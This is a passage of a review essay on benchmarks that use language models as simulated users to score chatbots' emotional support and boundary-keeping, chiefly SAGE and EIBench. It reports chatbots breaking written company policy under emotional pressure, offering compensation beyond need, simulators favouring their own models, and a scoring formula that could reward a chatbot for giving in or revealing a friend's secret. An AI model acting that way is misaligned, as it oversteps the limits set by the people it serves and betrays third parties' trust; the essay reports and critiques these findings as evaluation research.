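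"Sentient Agent as a Judge" also concludes that social cognition is "orthogonal" to general helpfulness, because SAGE ranks models differently from Arena. Orthogonal means uncorrelated, but the two sets of scores have a rank correlation of about 0.77 across the 18 models, so SAGE and Arena mostly agree on which models are strong and which are weak. Some models did rank very differently, such as Claude 3.7 with reasoning, which was 21st on Arena and eighth on SAGE. The remaining disagreement may reflect social skill, but chance and the simulated user's tastes also contribute to it.

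The leaderboard is out of date as a guide to current models. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, had scored between 91 and 99 on the same benchmark after training for emotional support, with newer models as judges. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, its score rose from 9.1 before training to 91.4 afterwards.

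### One model as both user and judge

The leaderboard is useful only if the emotion score tracks how well a chatbot supports people. The main evidence Zhang and colleagues offer is two correlations based on ten models.

For the first, they used a short form of the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire for assessing relationships, especially in counselling. It has 12 statements about whether the other person understands, values and is honest with the respondent. DeepSeek-V3 read the simulated user's inner thoughts from the whole conversation and rated each statement as if it were the user. These ratings correlated with the emotion score at 0.82.

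For the second, DeepSeek-V3 read the dialogue itself and rated 15 statements about how natural the chatbot seemed, how attentive it seemed and how much connection the user felt. Gemini 2.5 Pro had come up with these three headings. This time the correlation was 0.79.

Both results are circular, because DeepSeek-V3 also played the user. Suppose it wrongly predicts that lonely people love proverbs. When a chatbot offers Maya a proverb, DeepSeek-V3 writes that she feels deeply understood and adds 10 points to her emotion score. Later it reads this thought and rates her as having felt understood. A real person in Maya's situation might have disliked the proverb, but the emotion score and the inventory rating still rise together, so an error that DeepSeek-V3 makes in both roles cannot lower the correlation between them.

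The inventory result shows that the numbers fit the thoughts. This check is worth doing, because a simulator that wrote angry thoughts and added 10 points would have failed it. But the simulator writes the thoughts and the change in score in the same piece of text, in the first step of each turn. Agreement between them is therefore a form of reliability and only weak evidence of validity.

The dialogue ratings are somewhat more independent because the rater has no access to the user's inner thoughts. But it does get the user's messages, and the emotion score has already shaped their tone. A user at 100 thanks the chatbot and says goodbye, while a user who has dropped below 10 breaks off the conversation. The rater can easily infer satisfaction or disappointment from such an ending, and it still applies the same ideas about comfort as the user.

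The inventory's reputation can make the result look stronger than it is. Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025), in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, criticise SAGE for the gap between its simulated user and real people, but accept its calibration against human relationship scales. Psychologists designed the inventory for people to describe their own relationships, and no person filled it in for the SAGE study. Using a judge from another model family would remove some of the shared errors, but the judge would still be reading invented thoughts. A stronger test would have real people talk to the chatbots and fill in the inventory themselves.

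Using one model in several roles could also inflate the scores of related models. In EIBench, Zhu and colleagues found that each of the two models they used as simulators scored higher when it simulated the user than when the other model did. DeepSeek-V3 itself ranks 12th on SAGE's leaderboard, with a score of 37.6, so any such bias wasn't enough to rank it highly.

### Changing the model that plays the user

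Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test on ten models with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, and Gemini 2.5 in its reasoning mode each acting as the simulated user. The rank correlations between the four rankings ranged from 0.84 to 0.94, with the lowest between the rankings produced with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o as the user. A correlation of 0.84 is roughly what results if six of the ten models each move two places.

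The stable order is better evidence than the two circular correlations, since an error peculiar to DeepSeek-V3 would probably have changed it. It does not rule out errors that all the simulators share. Two of the four simulators are the same Gemini model with and without reasoning, so only three different models were tested as simulators. The ten chatbots also differed widely in strength, which makes a stable order easier to get.

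The scores were much less stable than the ranking. The ten models averaged 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 as the user, 58.3 with Gemini 2.5, 63.9 with Gemini 2.5 in reasoning mode and 64.8 with GPT-4o. In spot checks, GPT-4o rewarded surface reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 gave little credit for comfort that didn't address the cause of the trouble. An emotion score of 60 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which model played the user.

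Later studies confirm this. When Huang and colleagues used three judges, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 31.9 with GPT-5.5. The order of the seven systems barely changed, but most of their scores were far apart.

Rankings are less stable when the chatbots are more alike. Xu and colleagues compared four ways of running the same chatbot, Seed-1.6-36B. With DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated user, a plain prompt scored 59.2, PRINCIPLES 67.9, MetaMind 70.2, and their own method, UKA, 73.0. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the simulated user, all four scores fell. UKA stayed first with 55.9, but MetaMind dropped from second to last with 49.0, just below the plain prompt. SAGE can separate strong chatbots from weak ones under several simulators, but it isn't a dependable way to choose between two similar ones.

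### What people judged

Zhang and colleagues checked SAGE against human judgment only at single steps in the conversation. They sampled 100 points from the dialogues and asked four annotators whether the user's emotion score should go up or down. The simulator's answer matched an individual annotator's 85.3 percent of the time on average, and the majority's 90 percent of the time. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other only 78.5 percent of the time.

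The simulator agreed with people more than they agreed with one another, as one would expect from a good predictor of their shared opinion. Suppose that each case has one expected answer and that each annotator gives it with probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.785 when p is about 0.88. Even a perfect predictor of the expected answer would match an individual annotator only about 88 percent of the time, so the simulator's 85.3 percent is close to the limit.

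It matters more that the annotators predicted a fictional person's feelings and did not report their own. They had the same information as the simulator, including the background reaction rules. If a quick fix lowers Maya's mood under these rules, anyone who reads them can tell that the remark about the club should lower her score. The result is good evidence that the simulator follows its rules, but it can't show that the rules are true to life.

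The question also covered only the direction of the change, so adding 1 point counted as the same answer as adding 10. Over ten turns, that difference can decide whether a conversation ends in success. The annotators then read the simulator's inner thoughts and judged its reasoning reasonable 89.5 percent of the time. This test was easier because they were approving an explanation they had been given rather than coming up with their own.

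Two later studies compared SAGE scores with people's preferences between chatbots, and the scores did not always match the preferences. Xu and colleagues showed three annotators 40 pairs of conversations from the benchmark without saying which method had produced which. With Seed-1.6-36B, UKA won only 45 percent of its comparisons with the plain prompt, although its emotion score was nearly 14 points higher. With Qwen3-235B, its emotion score was almost 20 points higher and it won 58 percent. Forty pairs give a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so people could slightly prefer either method, but a strong preference for UKA with Seed-1.6-36B is unlikely.

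Huang and colleagues had 15 annotators with backgrounds related to psychology choose the best of three replies, each from a model trained with a different method. Their own method won 51.5 percent of the choices and also ranked first on SAGE. MICA and RLVER were nearly tied among the annotators, with 23.9 and 24.6 percent, but on SAGE MICA scored 79.0 and RLVER 46.5 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge. The annotators saw single replies rather than whole conversations, and a vote for the best of three gives limited information about second place. MICA's advantage on SAGE may come from how it sustains a conversation, or from how well it suits the simulated user.

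## Scoring a conversation against a realistic good outcome

In SAGE, the ideal ending for every simulated user is an emotion score of 100. That suits someone who wants comfort, but not a customer who has just heard that the shop won't refund him. He is unlikely to leave delighted however well the chatbot treats him, and a test that requires delight would count every honest refusal as a failure. EIBench, which Zhu and colleagues at Nanjing University and Alibaba released in June 2026, gives each scenario its own target, the best outcome a good conversation could realistically reach.

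### Four kinds of scene

The benchmark has 2,009 scenarios for training and 213 for testing. Zhu and colleagues sort them by whose side the situation comes from and by whether the model mainly has to regulate the user's feelings or its own conduct. Regulating its own conduct means keeping its tone and position steady.

| Scene | What the model regulates | Source of the situation | Example | Test scenarios |
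|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | The user's distress | An event in the user's life | A woman laid off after eight years can't face telling her family | 51 |
| Defense | Its own boundary and tone | Pressure from the user | A customer demands a refund after the deadline | 64 |
| Repair | The user's trust | The model's mistake | The model plays a partner who forgot an anniversary | 52 |
| Charm | Its own effort to build rapport | The model's initiative | The model plays a new student meeting a reserved roommate | 46 |

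SAGE covers only the first of these scenes. People wrote or collected the core of each test scenario's story, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote it as two profiles. The simulated user's profile describes who they are, how they talk and what they want. The profile for the model under test describes its role, the facts it knows and its goal.

### Two scales and three anchors

The simulated user keeps two scores between 0 and 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship. The kind of negative emotion depends on the scene. Users in Support feel sad or hopeless, those in Charm feel put off or guarded, and those in Repair and Defense feel angry. The relationship score reflects how willing the user is to trust the model and keep talking. After each reply, the simulator writes a short reflection and changes each score by up to 8 points, or 10 in extreme cases. It is instructed to penalise lecturing,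 long-winded and repetitive replies, and not to calm down because of one nice sentence.

Each scenario has three state anchors on each scale: a start value, a success value and a failure value. A final value x then earns a score f(x):

- If x has moved towards success, f(x) = (x − start) / (success − start).
- If x has moved towards failure, f(x) = −(x − start) / (failure − start).

The start value therefore scores 0, the success value +1 and the failure value −1. Scores cannot go above +1 or below −1. The total is the simple average of the two scores.

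Suppose the customer with the late refund starts with a negative emotion of 80, where success is 30 and failure is 95. His relationship number starts at 20, where success is 50 and failure is 0. The chatbot is sympathetic and says a colleague will look into the case, but it avoids saying whether he will get his money. His negative emotion falls to 60, but he suspects the chatbot is stalling, and his relationship number drops to 10.

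- Negative emotion: (60 − 80) / (30 − 80) = +0.4
- Relationship: −(10 − 20) / (0 − 20) = −0.5
- Total: (0.4 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.05

A benchmark that tracked only emotion would have recorded +0.4, a moderate success, although the customer now trusts the chatbot less than before. The combined score of −0.05 is also misleading, because it is almost what the chatbot would have received if the conversation had changed nothing. Readers need the two separate scores to see that the customer is calmer but may never come back, and the leaderboard gives only the combined score.

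The formula also lowers the score more for a setback than it raises it for equal progress whenever the start is closer to failure than to success. In the example, each extra point of anger lowers the score by about 0.067, because failure is only 15 points away, while each point less raises it by 0.02. If one conversation lowers the customer's anger by 10 points and another raises it by 10, the emotion scores are +0.2 and −0.67. They average about −0.23, even though average anger is the same as at the start.

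Full marks are also hard to reach. Bringing the customer's anger down from 80 to 30 takes at least seven replies at the usual maximum of 8 points each, and the simulator's instructions allow large improvements only at the end of a run of good replies. Zhu and colleagues set a limit of eight turns. An average score far below the maximum may therefore be due as much to how slowly the simulated users are allowed to change as to how badly chatbots treat them.

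### Who decides what a good outcome is

Gemini 3.1 Pro proposes the anchors. It has to imagine the most realistic successful ending, using a rubric that matches scores to visible behaviour. For instance, a user with a negative emotion score between 21 and 40 is polite but pointed, while one between 61 and 80 gives cutting replies and may threaten to complain. A second language model then checks that the anchors fit the profiles, that success is achievable, and that failure is clearly worse than the start. It may change an anchor only if the original is clearly unreasonable. The researchers also checked the anchors for the test scenarios by hand.

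The choice of anchor can turn a failure into a success. If the success value for the customer's anger were 50 instead of 30, the same fall from 80 to 60 would score +0.67, and the total would rise from −0.05 to +0.08. The anchors are the same for every model, so a lenient anchor doesn't directly favour any of them, but it affects whether the average for a whole type of scene is above or below zero.

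Clinicians have a much older version of this method. Goal attainment scaling, which began in outpatient mental health services more than fifty years ago, scores each client on their own goals, from −2 for much worse than expected to +2 for much better. Berry, Marceau and Lunn (2023), in *Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling*, tried a simplified form with 25 women in residential treatment for substance use. Each woman chose goals from a menu and gave her current level and the best level she could realistically reach, and a calculator filled in the levels between. In their worked example, a client remembers her pen and notepad for five of ten weekly sessions, and the expected outcome is eight.

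The client helps set the scale, which is impossible in EIBench because the users are fictional. Berry and colleagues list the main criticisms of the older method: subjective scoring, goals that are too easy or too hard, and unequal steps between levels. All of these also apply to anchors that a language model proposes. A second model can catch an anchor that contradicts the profile, but it is less likely to catch the error if both models misjudge how far an angry customer can calm down in eight turns. People who handle complaints for a living could set the anchors for a sample of scenarios, which would show how far off the models' anchors are.

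### Every model scored below zero on Defense

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 models, with Qwen3-Max as the main simulated user and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a second one. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones. The table lists eight of the 15, with scores multiplied by 100. The scene scores and the first average come from the tests with Qwen3-Max, and the last column gives each model's rank in a human comparison.

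| Model | Support | Charm | Repair | Defense | Average | Average, DeepSeek as user | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.5 | 43.8 | 17.9 | −14.6 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.0 | 41.5 | 14.5 | −9.5 | 21.4 | 22.7 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 45.7 | 32.0 | 14.1 | −2.4 | 20.6 | 14.8 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.3 | 31.3 | 18.6 | −2.5 | 20.0 | 21.5 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 42.1 | 37.3 | 17.6 | −8.8 | 19.8 | 21.9 | 10 |
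| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0 | 37.0 | 18.1 | −11.1 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.4 | 28.0 | 12.2 | −7.8 | 14.4 | 23.3 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | −43.3 | 14.6 | −35.9 | −21.4 | −22.4 | −23.7 | 15 |

Every model except Qwen3-8B scored above zero on Support, Charm and Repair, but no model did on Defense. Models that were good at comfort were not always good at refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest Support score but came 11th on Defense, about level with Qwen3-32B, which was next to last overall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual training of chatbots encourages warmth and attentiveness, which are most of what Support and Charm require.

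They read a negative score as meaning that the user ends up worse off than at the start. This is true of a single conversation, at least on balance, but not necessarily of an average, because setbacks can count more than progress. Gemini's average of −2.5 could come from users who were on average slightly calmer at the end. It could also be due to chance, since there were only 64 Defense scenarios.

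The lopsided formula can't fully explain the difference between Defense and the other scenes. Users in Repair start even closer to failure on the relationship scale, at about 10 points on average in the training scenarios, compared with 16 in Defense, yet nearly all the models scored above zero on Repair. But Zhu and colleagues report scene scores only for the main simulator, Qwen3-Max, and all 15 models faced the same scenarios and anchors, so the result could still partly depend on how Qwen3-Max plays a person who isn't getting their way.

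### Keeping a boundary while calming the user

In one Defense scenario, the simulated user is Lin, who has fallen out with Sam, a mutual friend, and is messaging Wei late at night after a drink or two. Lin wants Wei to agree that Sam was out of line and to either text Sam about it or drop Sam from the group's weekend plan. The model under test plays Wei, who has heard only one side of the story. Wei knows that Sam's mother is in hospital, but Lin doesn't, and Sam has asked Wei to keep it quiet. The model has to make Lin feel heard without taking sides or breaking the confidence. Under the profile, Lin must not soften at all in the first three or four turns, whatever Wei writes.

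Zhu and colleagues read a sample of Defense conversations and found two common failures. Some models stuck rigidly to their position and offered little comfort or practical explanation. Others wrote long, polite, formulaic replies that never addressed what the user was worried about.

Qwen3-8B was rigid with a customer who demanded a refund 35 days after a purchase, when the limit was 14 days. The model restated the limit in nearly the same words each time, and the customer ended with a negative emotion of 91 and a relationship number of 8, for a score of −0.81. A version that the researchers had trained with the simulator asked what had stopped working. The problem was a missing feature, and the model offered to request a fix and to credit the customer for the wasted time. This conversation ended with a negative emotion of 52 and a relationship number of 58, for a score of +0.38.

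Zhu and colleagues describe the offer as fitting the policy, and the chatbot did not give the refund. But the formula would not have lowered the score if it had, because both scales measure the user's state and no term checks whether the model kept its boundary. If Wei agrees to drop Sam from the weekend, Lin will probably calm down and feel closer to Wei, so the score should rise. Telling Lin about Sam's mother might raise it even faster. A model that stood firm can therefore get a worse Defense score than one that gave in. Telling the two apart would require a separate check that compares the model's replies with the limits in its own profile.

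*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that scores how a chatbot handles customer complaints and separately records any compensation the chatbot offers at its own discretion. Its 2,500 scenarios are based on real complaints posted to companies on X. The simulated customer reveals the story bit by bit, depending on how the chatbot responds. A judge then marks the handling from 1 to 5 for courtesy, process and outcome.

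The chatbots often offered money before they understood the problem. Qwen3-32B made its first offer in its opening reply in 92 percent of conversations, when the customer had told less than a fifth of their story. It offered about 40 percent more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but got lower marks for quality in all five industries. Very aggressive customers could push chatbots into giving far too much, and the chatbots failed to take the initiative with passive customers.

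After Ng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on well-handled complaints, its quality mark rose from 2.95 to 3.58. The share of simulated customers who accepted the outcome rose from 79 to 96 percent, even though the average offer fell from about $86 to $45. So a chatbot doesn't have to make larger offers to get more customers to agree, at least when a language model plays the customers. The study didn't compare the chatbot with human staff and doesn't show how much better a skilled person would do.

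Chatbots also break rules that don't involve money. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots that use software tools to carry out tasks for emotional users, such as changing a booking, and must follow a company's written policy. Stronger models broke the policy less often than weaker ones, but in some conditions even the stronger models' violation rates reached about 67 percent in telehealth and 91 percent in telecoms. Every user in the benchmark has an assigned emotion, so these rates don't show how often the same models would break the rules for a neutral customer.

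Singh and colleagues found that empathetic replies came with more follow-up questions in every group of models. These replies were associated with lower task success when users were cheerful and with some small gains when users were sad. These are only associations, and a chatbot may well use more sympathetic language because a task is already going badly. The results also depended heavily on which model played the user. GLM-5.3 completed 52 percent of tasks when a Qwen model played the user and 79 percent when GLM-5.2, an earlier model from its own family, did.

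Doctors face the same difficulty when a patient asks for a medicine that wouldn't help. *Media, messages, and medication*, a review of how doctors handle such requests, describes several ways of declining without a flat no. A doctor can suggest another treatment, promise to phone in a few days, or agree to reconsider if the patient hasn't improved by a certain date. In a trial where actors played patients with depression, doctors who used these strategies got better ratings than doctors who rejected or ignored the request, so a doctor can evidently refuse and keep the patient's goodwill. In another of the review's examples, the doctor hands over an antibiotic prescription and asks the patient not to fill it if things improve by Wednesday. This is less clearly a refusal, since the patient leaves with the prescription, and a score based on the patient's mood would not show that the doctor had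 partly given in.

### Two simulators that favoured their own models

Changing the simulator made little difference to most models' averages, but the two models that also served as simulators scored much higher with themselves as the user. Qwen3-Max scored 20.6 (3rd place) with itself and 14.8 (11th) with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 23.3 (2nd) with itself and 14.4 (10th) with Qwen3-Max. Zhu and colleagues call this self-bias. It resembles the self-preference of model judges, although here the simulator reacts to replies rather than grading them.

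Both shifts go in the expected direction, but there are only two of them. MiniMax-M2.5, which never played the user, gained 9.2 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro took over that role, slightly more than DeepSeek itself gained. Any favouritism also didn't extend to the rest of the Qwen family, since Qwen3.6-Max-Preview did slightly worse with Qwen3-Max as the user than with DeepSeek. Leaving a simulator's own model out of its ranking is still a sensible precaution. After Zhu and colleagues removed both simulator models, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.93.

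### Where people and simulators disagreed

For a comparison with human judgment, Zhu and colleagues had people play the user. An annotator read a scenario's user profile, chatted in character with two unnamed models side by side, and chose the one that had handled the situation better. The choice was meant to reflect both how the annotator had felt as the user and whether the model had met the goal of the scene. All 42 annotators had agreed with experts on more than 70 percent of the items checked in a trial round. The researchers used the annotators' 4,416 comparisons to calculate Elo ratings, which estimate each model's strength from its wins and losses.

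This is better evidence than SAGE's human check because people wrote the user's messages themselves and felt the effect of the replies, although they were playing a part. Their ranking correlated at 0.82 with the Qwen3-Max simulator's ranking and at 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, again excluding the simulator's own model.

Two weak models account for much of this agreement. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B ranked 14th and 15th with both simulators and with people. Without them, the correlations with the human ranking fall to about 0.7 and 0.5. Like SAGE, EIBench is therefore less dependable for choosing between strong models.

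The Gemini models gained the most when people replaced the simulators. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked 4th with one simulator and 5th with the other, and Gemini 3 Flash ranked 8th and 10th, but people ranked them 1st and 2nd. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 1st with both simulators to 4th with people, and Kimi-K2.6 fell from 5th and 4th to 10th. Some of these differences in rank mean little, because the models that people ranked 8th to 11th are only 11 Elo points apart. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude is 68 points, which corresponds to Gemini winning about 60 percent of their direct comparisons.

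Zhu and colleagues concluded from samples of the conversations that a model's position in relation to the user affects people more than it affects the simulators. Gemini often used phrases such as "let's figure this out together", which put it on the user's side, while Claude tended to write as an outside helper. Kimi's replies sometimes included its inner monologue, which several annotators found unnatural.

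The explanation is plausible, especially for Kimi, but the researchers arrived at it after they knew the ranking. They could test it by adding the inclusive phrases to Claude's replies, removing them from Gemini's, and asking people to choose again. The two methods also combine results differently, which may explain some of the difference between the rankings. A comparison counts a narrow win the same as a large one, while EIBench averages the margins and penalizes setbacks heavily. A model that people slightly prefer in most conversations, but that does very badly in a few, could lead the human ranking and still come fourth or fifth with a simulator.

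The human comparison can't show what happened on Defense either. Zhu and colleagues published only overall ratings from it, and people choosing between two models always pick one as better, even if both left the user angrier than before.

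## How simulated users differ from real people

When people took over the user's part in EIBench, the order of the leading chatbots changed. How much this matters depends on what a simulated user is for, because "realistic" can mean three different things:

- Sounding like a person means that its messages could pass for something a person typed.
- Reacting like a person means that a reply changes its mood and behaviour as it would change those of a person in the same situation.
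- Ranking like people means that the chatbots that do best with it also do best with people.

A simulated user can sound like a real person, react like one, or rank chatbots correctly without doing the other two. Suppose a simulated user called Maya misses her oldest friend. One version of her types "idk he just hasnt replied" and, when the chatbot suggests a club, answers "omg good idea, feeling better already". She sounds like a person, but few people in her position would cheer up so fast. Another version writes flawless paragraphs, yet turns cold after the club suggestion and opens up after a patient question. Her writing sounds artificial, but her reactions are plausible. Either version might still rank two chatbots correctly, or rank them wrongly because of some odd preference.

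Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of validity in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. A benchmark has concurrent validity if its results match those from real conversations, and content validity if its simulated conversations resemble real ones. They found that researchers often check only concurrent validity.

### Sounding like a person

Simulated users already sound natural, at least one message at a time. In *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025), 16 evaluators read 200 conversations cut off at various points and compared a simulated help-seeker's next message with the original one. They found the two about equally natural. But a single message can't show whether a user gives in too quickly, which only becomes visible over several turns.

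Model judges measure this kind of realism poorly. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that use software tools, a judge gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851 and a reference set of dialogues 0.772. The paper attributes the gap partly to length, because the marking scheme gives credit for follow-up messages, and partly to a wordy, cooperative style that the judge scored as fluent.

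### Politer, wordier and more forthcoming

The largest direct comparison of behaviour comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same chatbot. Liu and colleagues had seven simulators pursue the same aims as the users in about 1,000 real chatbot conversations on 16 subjects, including mental health.

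*Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) compared 64 practice counselling chats between students with 74 in which students counselled a simulated client. Both sets used the same case studies.

| Measure | People | Simulated users | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29% | 1% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
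| Polite messages | 15% | 49% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| User's words per conversation | 150 | 90 to 2,102 | Liu and colleagues |
| Client's sentences exploring the problem | 59% | 45% | Rudolph and colleagues |
| Client's sentences about solutions | 11% | 18% | Rudolph and colleagues |
| Client's sentences of farewell and closing | 6% | 12% | Rudolph and colleagues |

Simulated customers also gave more information at once. A person might ask for help with a return and mention a first name, while a simulator would add an email address, an order number and a date. When something went wrong, people complained that the situation was ridiculous, while simulators more often tried another approach. These differences made the chatbot's work easier, and it succeeded in up to 77.8 percent of tasks with simulated customers, compared with 63.6 percent with people.

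The other two studies found similar differences. Six of Liu and colleagues' seven simulators wrote two to fourteen times as many words as the real users. Simulated users also tended to reveal more about their relationships and plans, express more joy and be satisfied more easily. Some of the difference may come from the chatbots, because all the simulators talked to GPT-4o-mini and the real users had talked to other models.

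In the counselling chats, the simulated clients stated their problems early and moved on to solutions. The students counselling them spent 12 percent of their sentences on steering the conversation, compared with 23 percent when a fellow student played the client. An easy user can therefore hide a skill that the test should measure. The simulated clients ran on Mixtral 8x7B, an old and fairly small model, so newer simulators may do better.

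Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to clinical or open-ended social conversations. The exact rates and the 14-point gain in success shouldn't be applied to emotional support. The direction of the findings probably can be, because the counselling chats show the same early disclosure in a setting much closer to support. The findings on anger are harder to transfer, because a customer who snaps at a chatbot over a booking error is in a very different situation from Maya, who is angry with Jonas and perhaps with herself.

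### Emotional range and recovery

In *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) asked ten Americans aged 18 to 25 to message one another for about three weeks. Each person had two partners, which produced ten conversations of about 21 sessions each. The researchers compared these with similarly long conversations between language models, taken from an earlier dataset.

The people expressed a wider variety of emotions than the language models and differed more from one another. GPT-4o-mini scored the empathy in each message from 0 to 6, and the speakers' averages ranged from 0.87 to 3.53. The language models were mostly upbeat, and highly empathic even about sad subjects. Lee and colleagues also conclude that real conversations grow more intimate over time, but their detailed figures give little support for this. They list 16 cases, each covering one speaker in one conversation, and intimacy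 rose in only 5. The participants were making small talk rather than seeking help.

People who seek help can sound much gloomier than simulated users. Heo, Jin and Jo (2026), in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, trained a small model on 11,066 support conversations from Reddit to play help-seekers. They compared it with earlier simulators, including ESC-Judge, which instructs GPT-4o to play the user. On a scale from −1 to 1, the tone of ESC-Judge's users averaged 0.92, although they all had a problem to discuss. The Reddit-trained users averaged −0.06. The measure counts positive and negative words, so polite thanks raise the score even when the user still feels bad.

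*Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared real and simulated clients in cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts. It used 58 real sessions from public videos and ten samples of 58 model-written sessions about the same kinds of problem, and estimated emotion from the speakers' words. When their words became more or less positive than usual, simulated clients returned to their usual level faster than real ones in all ten comparisons. This is only a rough measure of how readily clients feel better, since it also counts a return from an unusually good mood.

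Wang and colleagues then compared how positive feeling changed over time in pairs of sessions. The average correlation was 0.014 between a simulated and a real client, 0.015 between two real clients, and 0.215 between two simulated clients. They take the first figure as a sign that simulated clients fail to reproduce real emotional paths, but real clients resembled each other no more closely. The correlation between simulated clients is more informative because, although low, it suggests that they partly follow a common script and real clients do not.

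None of these studies measured how readily people quit. Zhou and colleagues' participants had a task to complete. Liu and colleagues kept only conversations in which the user wrote at least four times, which excludes anyone who left after a bad first answer. *REALTALK* shows that people can go quiet without leaving. The median wait for a reply was about two minutes, but the longest was almost 28 hours. A simulated user in a turn-based benchmark answers every time until a rule ends the conversation.

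The closest evidence on quitting comes from Heo and colleagues, who measured how well simulators keep to an assigned conversation length. They used an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the assigned and actual length categories match more often. Five models given only instructions scored between 0.15 and 0.18, while the Reddit-trained simulator scored 0.74. These scores don't show whether SAGE's simulated users leave too early or too late.

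### Clients who give in too easily

Experts notice the same compliance when they compare simulated therapy clients with real ones. *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) concerns a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. The researchers simulated six real clients with each of three methods and had experts rate the sessions. The real clients scored clearly higher for realism than those simulated by any method. The simpler simulators' main fault was that their clients gave way too easily. The sample was small, but counsellors who practised with the simulated patients in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) also asked for more resistance and ambivalence, even though they found the patients' replies realistic.

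### Is the right ranking enough?

A benchmark builder could accept all of this and still argue that a leaderboard only needs to rank chatbots in the right order. On this view, overly forgiving simulated users would raise every chatbot's score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

Stated exactly, the argument depends on how the errors compare. Let h(A) and h(B) be the scores that people would give two chatbots, and let e(A) and e(B) be the amounts by which a simulator overrates them. If A is really better, it stays ahead as long as

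h(A) − h(B) > e(B) − e(A)

If a simulated user's errors shift two chatbots' scores equally, the ranking doesn't change. Suppose people would give chatbot A 60 and chatbot B 50. If a simulator adds 20 to each score, the results are 80 and 70, and A still wins. If it adds 10 to A's score and 25 to B's, the results are 70 and 75, and B wins. The errors can differ and still preserve the ranking, as long as the difference between them is smaller than the real gap between the chatbots. This is easier to achieve with a strong and a weak chatbot than with two good ones, where the gap is small, which fits the instability near the top of SAGE and EIBench.

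There is good reason to expect simulated users to distort some chatbots' scores more than others. If Maya mentions the quarrel with Jonas in her first message, this helps a chatbot that never asks questions but not one that would have drawn the story out of her. Heo and colleagues found that changing the simulated user can change how chatbots rank. They tested seven chatbots with several simulators and had GPT-4o-mini score the support from 1 to 5. With ESC-Judge as the user, three of the chatbots scored almost the same for the quality of their suggestions, with GPT-5-mini at 4.07, Llama-3-8B at 4.00 and a version of Llama trained on counselling data at 3.99. With the Reddit-trained user, they scored 2.82, 3.30 and 3.53, which reversed their order and widened the gaps, although their order for comforting stayed the same.

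Two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 60 of the conversations and found an even larger drop in the quality of suggestions, about 1.6 points, so the lower scores were not just the judge's reaction to gloomier users. However, both sets of users were simulated, so the comparison can't show which order real help-seekers would produce.

The argument also fails if a simulated user rewards a style that people dislike. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same survey about the chatbot as the human customers. GPT-5.1 rated the chatbot as more human than the customers did, by 1.11 points, which is more than half the width of the scale. This would do no harm if GPT-5.1 overrated every chatbot by the same amount, but a study with one main chatbot can't show whether it does. In EIBench, Kimi-K2.6's inner monologue may have put off people but not the simulated users.

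The best evidence that tests with simulated users can rank models much as real people do comes from tutoring and writing. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine models about maths problems or documents. They then compared people's ratings with a judge's ratings of simulated conversations. With a plain simulator, the rank correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Giving the simulator detailed profiles of the users' knowledge and habits raised it to 0.77 and 0.70.

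Two features of the study's design make these figures higher than a new benchmark is likely to achieve. The correlations cover 27 groups, each combining a model with a difficulty level or a type of document, so some of the agreement may come from differences in task difficulty rather than between models. The profiles also came from the conversations that the simulator was imitating, which the builder of a new benchmark doesn't have. Even a perfect ranking doesn't mean that the top chatbot is good enough for someone in distress.

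### Learning from real transcripts

Training on real conversations improves how simulated users write. Three graduate students in clinical psychology compared Heo and colleagues' simulated help-seekers with those of three older simulators and preferred the new ones in 62 to 80 percent of pairs, depending on the older simulator and the criterion. Lee and colleagues trained a model on one participant's messages and had it continue that person's other conversation. Its accuracy at matching whether the person reflected on their feelings rose from 62 to 77 percent, but the content of its messages came no closer to the person's.

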